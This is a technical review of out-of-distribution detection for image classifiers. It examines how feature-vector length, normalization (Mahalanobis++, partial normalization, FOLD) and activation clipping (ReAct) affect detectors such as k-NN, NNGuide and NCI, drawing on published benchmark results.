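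In GEODE, Abrahao sets explicit targets for the norm. The method makes artificial outliers by shuffling each feature dimension separately among the images in a batch. It then trains the network to give each outlier the length

t = 0.2 s² r,

where r is the average ID norm and s is the cosine similarity to the closest class mean. An outlier with s = 0.7 gets a target of about a tenth of the ID norm, and one with s = 0.1 a target near zero. On CIFAR-10, a further term lengthens ID vectors that fall below the average.

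After ordinary training, near-OOD vectors were only about 16% shorter than ID vectors on average, so the two groups probably overlap a good deal. GEODE raised the energy score's AUROC on near-OOD images from 87.58% to 92.30% but lowered k-NN's from 90.64% to 89.04%. Abrahao attributes this drop to changes in distances near class boundaries. A wider gap in length therefore helps scores that use length, but it doesn't necessarily help a nearest-neighbor detector.

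### When unfamiliar images have longer vectors

The strongest evidence against a general rule that outliers have shorter feature vectors comes from Müller and Hein, who compared the feature norms of ImageNet images with those of NINCO, a set of natural OOD images. In many networks, including some pretrained on larger datasets and some trained on ImageNet alone, the NINCO images had longer vectors. A detector that flags short vectors would tend to flag the ImageNet images instead. Contamination with ID objects can't explain this result, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed ImageNet objects from NINCO.

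Most networks gave fairly short vectors to images of a single color and images of random noise. Müller and Hein attribute this to the images' small variation in color, which often produces only small activations. A norm score would catch many of these images, whereas the unnormalized Mahalanobis distance often accepts them because their vectors are short.

Other networks show the usual pattern on NINCO. Liu and Qin scored images by the L1 norm alone on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and got an AUROC of 68.28% for NINCO, which means the ImageNet image had the larger norm in about two-thirds of ImageNet-NINCO pairs. The L1 norm can give different results from the Euclidean norm, as the SupCon results showed, but the network probably matters too. Müller and Hein point out that Park and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from simple networks trained for a long time.

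Yu and colleagues found that an earlier block of layers can give a better norm score than the last one. To choose the block without real OOD data, they make artificial outliers from ID images and pick the block with the largest ratio of ID to outlier norms.

Whether out-of-distribution (OOD) images have shorter or longer feature vectors than in-distribution images is most predictable after training that deliberately creates a large gap in length. Even for that training, Regmi and colleagues tested only small CIFAR images and warn that the results may not carry over to larger ones. Short vectors are also a fairly good warning sign for blank or noisy inputs. For natural images and an off-the-shelf ImageNet network, the direction of the difference has to be measured. Testing on noise images isn't enough, because the same network can produce short vectors for noise and long ones for natural OOD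 images.

### Multiplying by a classifier score

Several detectors compare directions first and then bring magnitude back separately. NNGuide, which Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, multiplies a classifier score by a measure of similarity to the feature bank:

S(x) = E(x) · G(x), where G(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ Eᵢ cos(zᵢ, z).

E(x) is the energy score of the test image, z is its feature vector, and Eᵢ is the energy score of the bank image with vector zᵢ. The sum runs over the k bank images with the largest values of Eᵢ cos(zᵢ, z). Park, Jung and Teoh use k = 10 and a random 1% of the training images as the bank. A high score indicates an ID image.

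The energy score depends on the length of the feature vector, unlike cosine similarity. When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy score is close to that logit, which grows in proportion to the vector's length. NNGuide therefore depends on the length of the test vector through E(x) and on the lengths of the bank vectors through the weights Eᵢ.

Park, Jung and Teoh removed parts of the formula one at a time. The table shows averages over five OOD sets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

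| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN (k-th cosine similarity) | 42.73 | 90.19 |
| Average cosine similarity | 43.96 | 90.71 |
| Energy | 40.01 | 90.80 |
| Energy plus k-NN similarity | 34.03 | 92.27 |
| Energy times k-NN similarity | 33.53 | 92.17 |
| NNGuide without the weights Eᵢ | 36.23 | 91.81 |
| G(x) alone | 30.31 | 91.58 |
| NNGuide | 27.81 | 92.89 |

G(x), which doesn't use the length of the test vector, accounts for most of the gain over k-NN. Giving more weight to bank images with high energy scores lowered FPR95 from 43.96% to 30.31%. Multiplying by the test image's own energy score reduced it by another 2.5 points. Without the weights, the same multiplication reduced it by 7.7 points, so the two steps seem to provide some of the same information.

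NNGuide shares the weaknesses of the scores it combines. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 64.56%, only slightly lower than the energy score's 66.27%. In Müller and Hein's test of 44 ImageNet networks, it averaged 44.8%, compared with 48.9% for k-NN and 53.0% for energy.

Park, Jung and Teoh also prove that the score can't be positive if the normalized test vector is at least 2 away from every bank vector. But non-negative activations keep that distance at or below √2, so the guarantee never applies to a network like ResNet-50. More usefully, the formula implies that if the test vector is at right angles to every bank vector, G(x) is zero, and so the final score is zero whatever the energy score is.

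### Adding a norm term

Liu and Qin's detector, NCI (for "neural collapse inspired"), adds the norm instead. Since neural collapse aligns each class's features with its weight vector, they compare the test vector h with the weight vector w_c of the predicted class and need no feature bank. With μ for the mean feature vector of the training data, the score is

S(x) = ‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, h − μ) + α‖h‖₁.

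The first term measures direction from the mean, with a bonus for classes with larger weight vectors. The second adds the L1 norm of the original vector, weighted by α. Liu and Qin also added this norm term to k-NN. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SSB-hard and NINCO are the near-OOD sets. The averages are computed from the five columns and differ slightly from those Liu and Qin print for the two combined scores.

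| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm alone | 68.80 | 68.28 | 90.86 | 88.16 | 78.47 | 78.9 |
| k-NN | 62.57 | 79.64 | 86.41 | 96.49 | 87.04 | 82.4 |
| k-NN + L1 norm | 64.29 | 81.76 | 92.76 | 97.85 | 90.17 | 85.4 |
| NCI without the norm | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 90.51 | 84.4 |
| NCI | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 | 96.63 | 92.98 | 88.8 |

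The norm is a weak score by itself, but adding it improves both direction-based scores on every set, so on this network length contains information that direction lacks. The k-NN gain may be slightly overstated, because Liu and Qin report the best result from four values of α.

The benefit of adding the norm to NCI varies with the network. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it left the average FPR95 almost unchanged (36.26% without the norm, 36.27% with it). On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it lowered the average slightly but raised FPR95 on NINCO from 30.68% to 33.79%, as expected if some natural outliers have long vectors. Liu and Qin choose α for NCI using images of random noise. Since noise tends to produce short vectors, this could favor a norm term that worsens detection on natural images.

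*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts NCI to language models, using the most probable next token in place of the predicted class. Its version of the score keeps the direction term and drops the norm.

### Why the same length hurts inside a distance

NNGuide and NCI use the feature length that normalization removed from k-NN. For a given direction, a longer vector always raises NCI's score and generally raises NNGuide's. By contrast, as a test vector at angle θ to a bank vector v grows from zero, its Euclidean distance to v first falls, reaches its minimum at length ‖v‖cos θ, and then rises without limit. Beyond that point, extra length makes an image look less familiar, even when long vectors are typical of ID images.

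The earlier example, with a bank vector of length 20, shows the effect. The table adds a third test vector, an outlier of length 80, and two simplified scores: the length times the cosine, as in NNGuide, and the cosine plus 0.01 times the length, as in NCI. A small distance indicates an ID image, as does a large value of any of the other three scores.

| Test vector | Length | Angle | Raw distance | Cosine | Length × cosine | Cosine + 0.01 × length |
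|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 40 | 30° | 24.8 | 0.87 | 34.6 | 1.27 |
| Short outlier | 10 | 60° | 17.3 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Long outlier | 80 | 60° | 72.1 | 0.50 | 40.0 | 1.30 |

Multiplying by the length or adding it corrects the raw distance's error on the short outlier and widens the gap between that outlier and the ID vector. The raw distance correctly identifies the long outlier, but both combined scores make it appear more familiar than the ID vector. The cosine ranks all three vectors correctly because it ignores length.

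When length and cosine are multiplied, the effect of length depends on the cosine, and a cosine of zero cancels it completely. Adding them instead lets a long enough vector make up for any angle, because a given increase in length adds the same amount in every direction. An advantage of the sum is that α can be set near zero when the norm is uninformative. The choice made little difference in Park, Jung and Teoh's experiment, where the simple product and the simple sum of energy and k-NN similarity were within half a point of each other on FPR95.

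Density estimates can also penalize a feature vector for being unusually long. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) trains a normalizing flow, a network that estimates probability densities, on the feature vectors of ID images. The paper notes that a perfect picture of a cat could count as OOD because its norm is unusually high and therefore rare. Normalizing the features substantially improved the detection of far-OOD images. The likelihoods from the normalized features also correlated with the original norms, even though the flow never received the lengths. Direction therefore seems to contain some of the same information as length, which would reduce what a detector loses by discarding the norm.

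## Where normalization helps, and how much of it

Sun and colleagues compared k-NN with and without normalization on a single network and found a difference of 61 points. Most later tests of normalization use the Mahalanobis distance instead. They cover many more networks, so they can show how much the benefit depends on the network, but not how large it is for k-NN, because the two distances don't respond to the length of the feature vector in quite the same way.

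### One covariance for all classes

The Mahalanobis detector summarizes the training features with a mean vector μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. The matrix records how much the features vary around their class means in each direction. The distance from a test vector h to class c is

d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

and the detector uses the smallest of these distances as its score. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 2 therefore counts as 4 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.04 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10.

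The formula assumes that each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Müller and Hein point out that this assumption also restricts the feature norms. The squared norm of a Gaussian vector has the mean ‖μ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. Its own variance simplifies to

Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ).

In many dimensions, the random deviations in different directions largely cancel, so the norm stays close to one value. Suppose a feature vector has 1,024 entries, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The squared norm then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the norm is about 45 and typically varies by 2%. The concentration is weaker if a few directions hold most of the variance.

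Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the features of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another). Random vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians had nearly equal norms within each class, as expected. The norms of the real training features varied much more, both within and between classes.

Differences in norm between classes also make a shared covariance inaccurate. Suppose two equally large classes, A and B, have the same spread of directions, but A's vectors are four times as long. Deviations from the class mean are then about four times as large in A, so the variance is about 16 times as large. If B's variance is 1, the shared variance is the average of 16 and 1, or 8.5. The table adds an outlier that is about as long as B's vectors but three times as far from B's mean as a typical image in B.

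| Image | Squared deviation | Distance with shared variance | Distance after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image of class A | 16 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Ordinary image of class B | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Outlier near class B | 9 | 1.06 | 9 |

Without normalization, the outlier looks more familiar than an ordinary image of class A. Normalization gives both classes the same variance, and the outlier then stands out clearly.

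Long ID vectors can also have larger raw k-NN distances than short outliers, so this part of the argument applies to k-NN too, but the part about the shared covariance fitting poorly doesn't.

On SwinV2-B, longer feature vectors got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. Many of the OOD images had fairly short vectors, so the detector accepted them as ID.

Müller and Hein also measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance. They squared the relative difference in random directions and averaged it over directions and classes. For SwinV2-B, normalization lowered this value from 0.26 to 0.12, so the typical difference fell from about 51% to 35%, which is a better fit but still far from exact.

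If the shared covariance suited every class equally well, the 5% of ID images that the detector rejects would come from nearly all the classes. Rejecting images at random would affect roughly 900 of the 1,000 classes, assuming about 50 test images per class. The rejected images came from 634 classes with the raw distance and 728 with the normalized distance.

### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides every training and test vector by its length and then computes the class means, the covariance and the distances as usual. They tested it on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks without retraining them. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD sets (NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) and for NINCO alone. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

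| Score | Normalization | Five sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | none | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis | full | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | none | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | full | 38.9 | 43.2 |
| k-NN | full | 48.9 | 61.5 |

Normalization improved the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The gain is larger on NINCO, which contains no ImageNet objects, so contaminated test sets can't explain it. SwinV2-B improved by an especially large amount on NINCO, from 58.2% to 31.3%.

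Normalization also fixed most failures on artificial images, such as noise and plain colors, whose short vectors often pass as inliers under the raw distance. Müller and Hein tested 17 types of such images and counted a test as failed if FPR95 was 10% or higher. Without normalization, SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 tests, a ConvNeXtV2 network failed 5, and a transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, failed 14. With normalization, all three networks passed every test.

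Normalization also helps beyond ImageNet. On eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Even with normalized features, k-NN had an average error 6.4 points higher than raw Mahalanobis distance, and it did worse than normalized Mahalanobis on all 44 ImageNet networks. Both normalized scores compare only the directions of features, so the 14-point difference between them must come from how they compare those directions. Normalized Mahalanobis measures the distance to class means and adjusts for the spread of the features, while k-NN measures the distance to individual training images without that adjustment. On these networks, this difference in method mattered more than whether the Mahalanobis detector normalized its features.

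Müller and Hein ran k-NN only on normalized features, so their 48.9% shows how well normalized k-NN performs on a wide range of networks, but not how much normalization helps.

### Networks with little to gain

The three ImageNet networks that got worse were two large vision transformers and a ResNet-50. Both transformers had been trained with "augreg", a carefully chosen combination of data augmentation and regularization. Their average FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The starting rates were among the lowest for the raw Mahalanobis distance, which left little room for improvement.

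Müller and Hein examined the first of these transformers in detail. Its feature norms vary about as much as the Gaussian model predicts and do not correlate with the Mahalanobis distance. The mismatch between class variances was 0.05 both before and after normalization. The raw distance already fit these features well, so normalization may have discarded useful information about length.

The training recipe alone doesn't determine the result, since two smaller augreg transformers improved by 5.0 and 7.5 points. The ResNet-50 is a less clear exception than the two transformers that normalization hurt. Its average worsened from 49.5% to 52.0%, but its NINCO result improved from 69.9% to 61.0%. On NINCO, normalization again hurt three networks, all of them augreg transformers.

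At the other extreme, the SupCon ResNet-50 gained 51 points, three times the next-largest gain, which was 17.1 points for a large SwinV2 transformer. The median gain over all 44 networks was just under 6 points.

Sun and colleagues also used a SupCon ResNet-50, so a typical gain for k-NN could be much closer to this median than to their 61 points. That is a guess until someone runs k-NN with and without normalization on a similar range of networks.

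Whether feature length is harmful depends on the score as well as the features, so normalization can help one score and hurt another on the same network. Normalization improved the relative Mahalanobis distance on 39 of the 44 networks, but it raised its FPR95 by 8 to 13 points on three ResNets without SupCon training. On two of those three, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152, normalization lowered the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

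### Overlap with another correction

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested normalization together with a second change to the Mahalanobis detector. They noticed that an ID image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, whereas an OOD image is more nearly equidistant from all of them. The distances of an ID image to the different classes therefore vary more. Their score adds this variance to the usual one:

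S(h) = −min_c d_c(h) + α Var_c[d_c(h)],

where α sets the weight of the variance and a high score indicates an ID image. The table gives the average FPR95 for three ImageNet networks on the same five OOD sets.

| Score | Raw features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 62.86 | 47.42 |
| Mahalanobis plus variance | 52.33 | 44.74 |

Normalization lowers the error by 15.4 points on its own, but only by 7.6 points once the variance term is present. The variance term lowers it by 10.5 points without normalization and 2.7 with it. The two changes therefore correct some of the same errors, and the share of an improvement that is due to normalization depends on what else the detector already does.

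The results also differ greatly between networks, which the average does not show. The next table gives the results for the Mahalanobis distance without the variance term and for normalized k-NN.

| Network | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, normalized | k-NN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.86 | 45.11 | 61.38 |
| Swin-B | 56.31 | 48.26 | 60.41 |
| ViT-B | 48.42 | 48.90 | 67.43 |

About 84% of the average gain comes from the ResNet-50. On the ViT-B transformer, FPR95 got slightly worse, although AUROC rose from 87.10% to 87.90%.

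Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 also had standard ImageNet training, but normalization raised its error by 2.5 points. The raw distance had an FPR95 of 49.5% on their network and 83.86% on the other, so the two networks probably have different trained weights. If so, normalization can help one network and hurt another with the same architecture.

Some of the ResNet-50's gain may also come from a constant added to the covariance matrix. To keep the matrix invertible, Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to the variance in every direction, with or without normalization. For normalized vectors with 2,048 entries, the variances can't add up to more than 1, so their average is below 0.0005. The constant is more than twice that, which makes the Mahalanobis distance behave much more like Euclidean distance. Raw features usually have larger variances, so the same constant changes them less. The comparison therefore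 mixes the effect of normalization with that of a stronger correction to the covariance. Consistent with this, the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean had almost the same average AUROC on normalized features as the Mahalanobis distance (87.39% against 87.75%).

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* compares normalized with raw features for a learned density score, which uses neither class means nor a covariance matrix. The results show a similar split between networks. The table gives AUROC in percent.

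| Network | Features | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | raw | 86.95 | 49.78 | 60.21 | 58.89 |
| ResNet-50 | normalized | 98.20 | 81.75 | 78.61 | 72.46 |
| Swin-T | raw | 87.87 | 89.27 | 82.27 | 79.56 |
| Swin-T | normalized | 92.94 | 92.15 | 81.96 | 77.02 |

On the ResNet-50, detection with the raw features is no better than guessing on iNaturalist, and normalization raises the average over the four sets by about 19 points. On Swin-T, a small transformer, normalization raises the average by just over 1 point and makes the results on the two scene sets slightly worse.

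### Removing only part of the length

If length is partly noise and partly information, it may help to remove some of it, as Janiak and colleagues do with their partial normalization:

φ_β(z) = z/‖z‖^β.

The new vector has length ‖z‖^(1−β), so with β = 1/2, a vector that was four times as long as another becomes only twice as long. Values of β below 0 exaggerate differences in length, and values above 1 make the longest vectors the shortest.

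The exponent β sets how much a difference in length counts compared with a difference in direction. Between two nearby raw vectors, a 10% difference in length adds as much to the distance as an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6°. With β = 1/2 it adds as much as an angle of 0.05 radians, and with β = 1 it adds nothing.

Janiak and colleagues choose β without using any OOD images. Their rule relies on two properties of the ID features after the transformation:

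1. The local dimension m(β) estimates how many independent directions the features spread out in around a typical vector. For a vector whose j-th nearest neighbor is at distance rⱼ, the estimate is −1 divided by the average of log(rⱼ/rₖ) over its k = 50 nearest neighbors. The rule averages this over the dataset.
2. The slope s(β) describes how quickly the variance within classes falls off from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the sorted variances.

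The rule multiplies the two to get P(β) = m(β)|s(β)| and evaluates P on a grid of β values from −2 to 2. It then picks the β inside the grid where P differs most from the average of its values at the two ends. This is the peak if the curve has a hump, or the lowest point if it has a dip.

On 12 vision transformers, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with full normalization, and 35.3% with the selected β. k-NN had 40.1%. The rule's advantage over full normalization comes mostly from two transformers. Full normalization raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% on one and from 25.3% to 28.2% on the other, while the selected β gave 35.8% and 25.3%. The rule therefore seems most useful for models whose features need little or no normalization.

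The reason for the rule is less convincing than its results. When Janiak and colleagues compared different networks, those with lower m|s| tended to detect outliers better. Within a single network, however, the rule usually picks the β with the highest m|s|. They acknowledge that the two patterns need not agree, but this leaves no simple explanation for choosing a peak or a dip. The best β also varied with the OOD set, so no rule that uses only ID data can be best for every kind of outlier.

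### When full normalization does serious harm

A much stronger warning against full normalization comes from Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. (This is a different group from the one that explained the feature norm as a measure of confidence.) Their detector, FOLD, uses the classifier's outputs instead of distances to training images. It first normalizes the feature vector partially,

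h̃ = h/‖h‖^α, with 0 < α ≤ 1,

and passes h̃ through the final layer. It then measures the curvature of the energy score, meaning how quickly its slope changes as h̃ changes. If p_c is the probability of class c and w_c is that class's weight vector, the total curvature works out to

Σ_c p_c‖w_c‖² − ‖Σ_c p_c w_c‖².

The curvature is the variance of the weight vectors, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and large when the probability is spread across classes with very different weights, so a high value indicates an unfamiliar image. Long feature vectors push the highest probability toward 1 and the curvature toward zero, even for OOD images. Partial normalization is meant to limit this effect.

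Park and colleagues tested seven scores that use the classifier's outputs, including three versions of FOLD, with no, partial and full normalization. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The experiments use the OpenOOD framework and probably follow its convention of treating OOD inputs as positive when computing FPR95, so the values aren't comparable with those of Müller and Hein.

| ID data | Score | None | Partial | Full |
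|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of seven | 54.67 | 37.23 | 36.71 |
| ImageNet-200 | average of seven | 43.30 | 40.38 | 81.19 |
| ImageNet-200 | highest class probability | 43.19 | 40.62 | 40.39 |
| ImageNet-200 | energy | 45.01 | 44.82 | 87.96 |

On CIFAR-10, partial and full normalization work about equally well. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, partial normalization helps a little, but full normalization nearly doubles the average error. The best α was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. With α = 0.2, most of the difference in length between vectors remains, so a vector that was four times as long as another is still about three times as long after normalization.

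Park and colleagues attribute the harm on ImageNet-200 to losing useful information about length. That can't be the whole explanation, because the highest class probability loses the same information and still improves slightly.

A more likely cause is the size of the logits. Shrinking a feature vector to length one also shrinks its logits, so a good match with one class barely changes the energy score. Suppose one of 200 classes has a logit of 1 and the others have 0. The energy score is 5.307, only 0.009 higher than if all the logits were 0. Adding 0.01 to every logit would change the score more. The highest class probability, however, rises from 0.50% to 1.35%, which is a clear difference if the detector only needs to rank images. With 10 classes, the same match raises the energy score by 0.16, which may be why full normalization is safer on CIFAR-10.

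Park and colleagues choose α from ID data alone. They make artificial outliers by removing the logit of the correct class from labeled images, then pick the α that best separates the original images from the altered ones. On ImageNet-200 this gave an FPR95 of 40.82%, close to the 40.30% they got with a fixed α. It did worse on CIFAR-100, with 57.52% compared to 51.62% for the fixed α.

The k-NN distance avoids the problem with small logits because it doesn't use logits. In Park and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-200, k-NN had an FPR95 of 40.43%, about the same as FOLD with partial normalization. The energy score's collapse is therefore no reason to avoid full normalization in k-NN. Partial normalization might still improve k-NN on networks where length is informative, but Park and colleagues tested it only on classifier-based scores, and Janiak and colleagues only on Mahalanobis distances.

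## How clipping high activations works in classifier-based detection

Sun, Guo and Li designed the clipping method ReAct for scores computed from logits, such as the energy score. A logit is a weighted sum of activations, so one very large activation can raise it substantially. Clipping limits how much any single unit can contribute.

### A few unusually active units

The method grew out of an observation about the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. Sun, Guo and Li averaged the activation of each of the layer's 2,048 units over many images. For ImageNet images, the averages are all about the same. For the plant photographs in iNaturalist, they vary widely, and a few units have very high averages. The averages for the other three OOD sets are also positively skewed, with a long right tail.

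Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of three units. An ID image with activations (0.9, 1.2, 0.8) gets a logit of 2.9 from them, while an OOD image with activations (0.1, 3.0, 0.2) gets 3.3, even though two of the three units hardly respond to it. Capping every activation at c = 1 lowers the ID image's logit slightly, to 2.7, but lowers the OOD image's to 1.3. The final layer then computes all the logits from the clipped activations, and the detector computes its score from those logits, without any retraining.

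### Choosing the threshold

ReAct clips every unit at the same threshold c, set at a percentile p of the activations on ID data. To choose p without real OOD images, Sun, Guo and Li tried seven percentiles on images of random noise. The 90th worked best and corresponds to c = 1.00. In an average ID image, 10% of the activations, or about 205 of 2,048, exceed that value, so clipping also changes the activations of ID images.

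The table shows how the energy score's results on the four usual OOD sets depend on the threshold. All values except c are percentages.

| Percentile | Threshold c | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
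| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Most of the benefit comes from clipping the very highest activations. Clipping at the 99th percentile, which affects only about 20 activations in an average ID image, gives half of the improvement, and clipping at the 95th gives 85% of it. Lower thresholds remove more of the ordinary variation between images, and at the 65th percentile the detector does much worse than with no clipping.

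A system can avoid the loss in classification accuracy from clipping by using the clipped activations to detect outliers and the original activations to classify the inputs it accepts.

### The 2021 results

Clipping activations at the 90th percentile lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%. This was 25 points lower than the result for ODIN, the best earlier score in the 2021 comparison. ODIN slightly alters the image and softens the class probabilities before taking the highest one. Several later methods have done better on the same four datasets.

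Clipping lowered FPR95 by 31 to 35 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, but by only 6.4 points on Textures, from 53.72% to 47.30%. Textures is also the dataset where k-NN had its lead over the energy score on a cross-entropy network.

Clipping also helped the highest class probability and ODIN, by 8.7 and 12.4 points, compared with 27.0 for the energy score. Clipping worked only near the end of the network. It raised the energy score's FPR95 to 84.83% when applied after the first of ResNet-50's four blocks, and to 63.87% after the third. Sun, Guo and Li attribute this to early layers responding to simple patterns such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar images share.

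### A model of the activations

To explain why clipping should affect OOD images more, Sun, Guo and Li model each ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, meaning a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ after ReLU. If t = (c − μ)/σ is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, clipping lowers the average activation by

σφ(t) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ(t)],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t.

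With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.042. With σ = 1, it gives 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.198. Doubling the spread makes clipping remove almost five times as much, because more of the distribution lies above the threshold and the excess values are larger.

OOD activations also have the long right tail. In the model, each unit has a typical activation for a given kind of OOD image, and individual images vary around it. A few units have very high typical values, so the pooled distribution is skewed. Sun, Guo and Li represent this with a distribution that has width (1 − ε)σ to the right of its peak and (1 + ε)σ to the left, so a negative ε gives positive skew. The table applies their formulas with μ = 0.5 and c = 1.

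| σ | ε | Mean before clipping | Amount removed | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.198 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.823 | 0.137 | 0.686 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.179 | 0.481 | 0.698 |

If the top row stands for ID images and the bottom row for OOD images, clipping removes more than eleven times as much from the OOD activations. But their mean is still higher than the ID mean afterwards. The excess has shrunk from 0.637 to 0.198 without changing sign. (The two symmetric cases both end at exactly 0.5 because ReLU's cutoff at 0 and the threshold at 1 are equally far from μ.)

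The model explains how clipping reduces a bias in favor of OOD images, but not why ID images scored higher in the experiment even without clipping. They probably did so because an ID image activates the units that have large weights for its class. The model omits this effect because it treats all units as interchangeable.

### From activations to logits

Suppose clipping lowers the average activation by δ more for OOD images than for ID images. The logit of class k then falls by an extra δ Σᵢ wₖᵢ for OOD images, where the sum runs over all the weights of that class. If this sum is positive for every class, all logits fall further for OOD images than for ID images, and so does the energy score.

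Sun, Guo and Li say that they can assume positive sums without loss of generality, because adding the same constant a to every weight changes neither the class probabilities nor the predicted class. That is true, but it also raises every logit by a times the sum of the activations, so the energy score rises by a‖h‖₁. This increase differs from image to image, and NCI adds the same kind of term by design. The assumption therefore restricts the network when the energy score is used. It doesn't restrict the network when the score is the highest class probability, but the conclusion is of little use there, since lowering all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. This may partly explain why clipping helped that score much less.

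Sun, Guo and Li add that their experiments don't need the condition, and that detection also improved when they enforced it by adding a constant to the weights. I would treat the derivation as a plausible account of one mechanism rather than a proof that clipping works.

### Batch normalization as a possible cause

Why would unfamiliar images produce such high activations at all? Sun, Guo and Li suggest batch normalization, a step inside many convolutional networks that keeps activations on a common scale. After training, it transforms each value z as

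γ(z − E[z])/√(Var[z] + ε) + β,

where the mean E[z] and variance Var[z] come from the training data, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is here a tiny number that prevents division by zero. ID images have about the same mean and variance as the training data, so their outputs stay in the usual range. OOD images may not. If a unit has a training mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a group of OOD images averages 4, those images end up four standard deviations above the mean.

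To test this, Sun, Guo and Li recomputed the mean and variance on a batch of OOD images and used those values to normalize the OOD activations. The high peaks disappeared, and the units' average activations became nearly equal, as they are for ID images. The energy score's AUROC, averaged over the four OOD sets, rose from 86.17% to 97.11%, compared with 92.95% for ReAct. They call this method an oracle because, in practice, no one knows in advance which images are OOD.

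The test supports the idea that mismatched statistics inflate OOD scores. It doesn't show that the high activations account for the whole effect, because recomputing the statistics changes every activation. Recomputing them also removes whatever the OOD images have in common, which could lower their scores for other reasons.

Batch normalization can't be the only cause either, because Sun, Guo and Li found similar irregular activations in networks with two other kinds of normalization. One network used group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image separately and so has no stored training statistics to mismatch. Clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 on that network from 66.28% to 51.58%. The other network used weight normalization, which rescales the weights instead of the activations, and clipping lowered its FPR95 from 50.34% to 26.80%. The largest reduction on the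 second network was on Textures, from 61.65% to 13.74%, although clipping had helped least on Textures with the original network.

### Later tests on other networks

ReAct's large improvement on the original ResNet-50 was unusual. Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, clipping lowered the energy score's average FPR95 only from 53.0% to 51.0%. It helped on 32 networks and hurt on 12. The largest gain was 16.8 points, on an EfficientNetV2, and the worst results were in the ResNet family.

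| Network | Energy | Energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 99.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.1 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 74.2 | 57.4 |

Without the first three rows, the average gain would be 3 points instead of 2. That is still far below 27, though Müller and Hein used different OOD sets.

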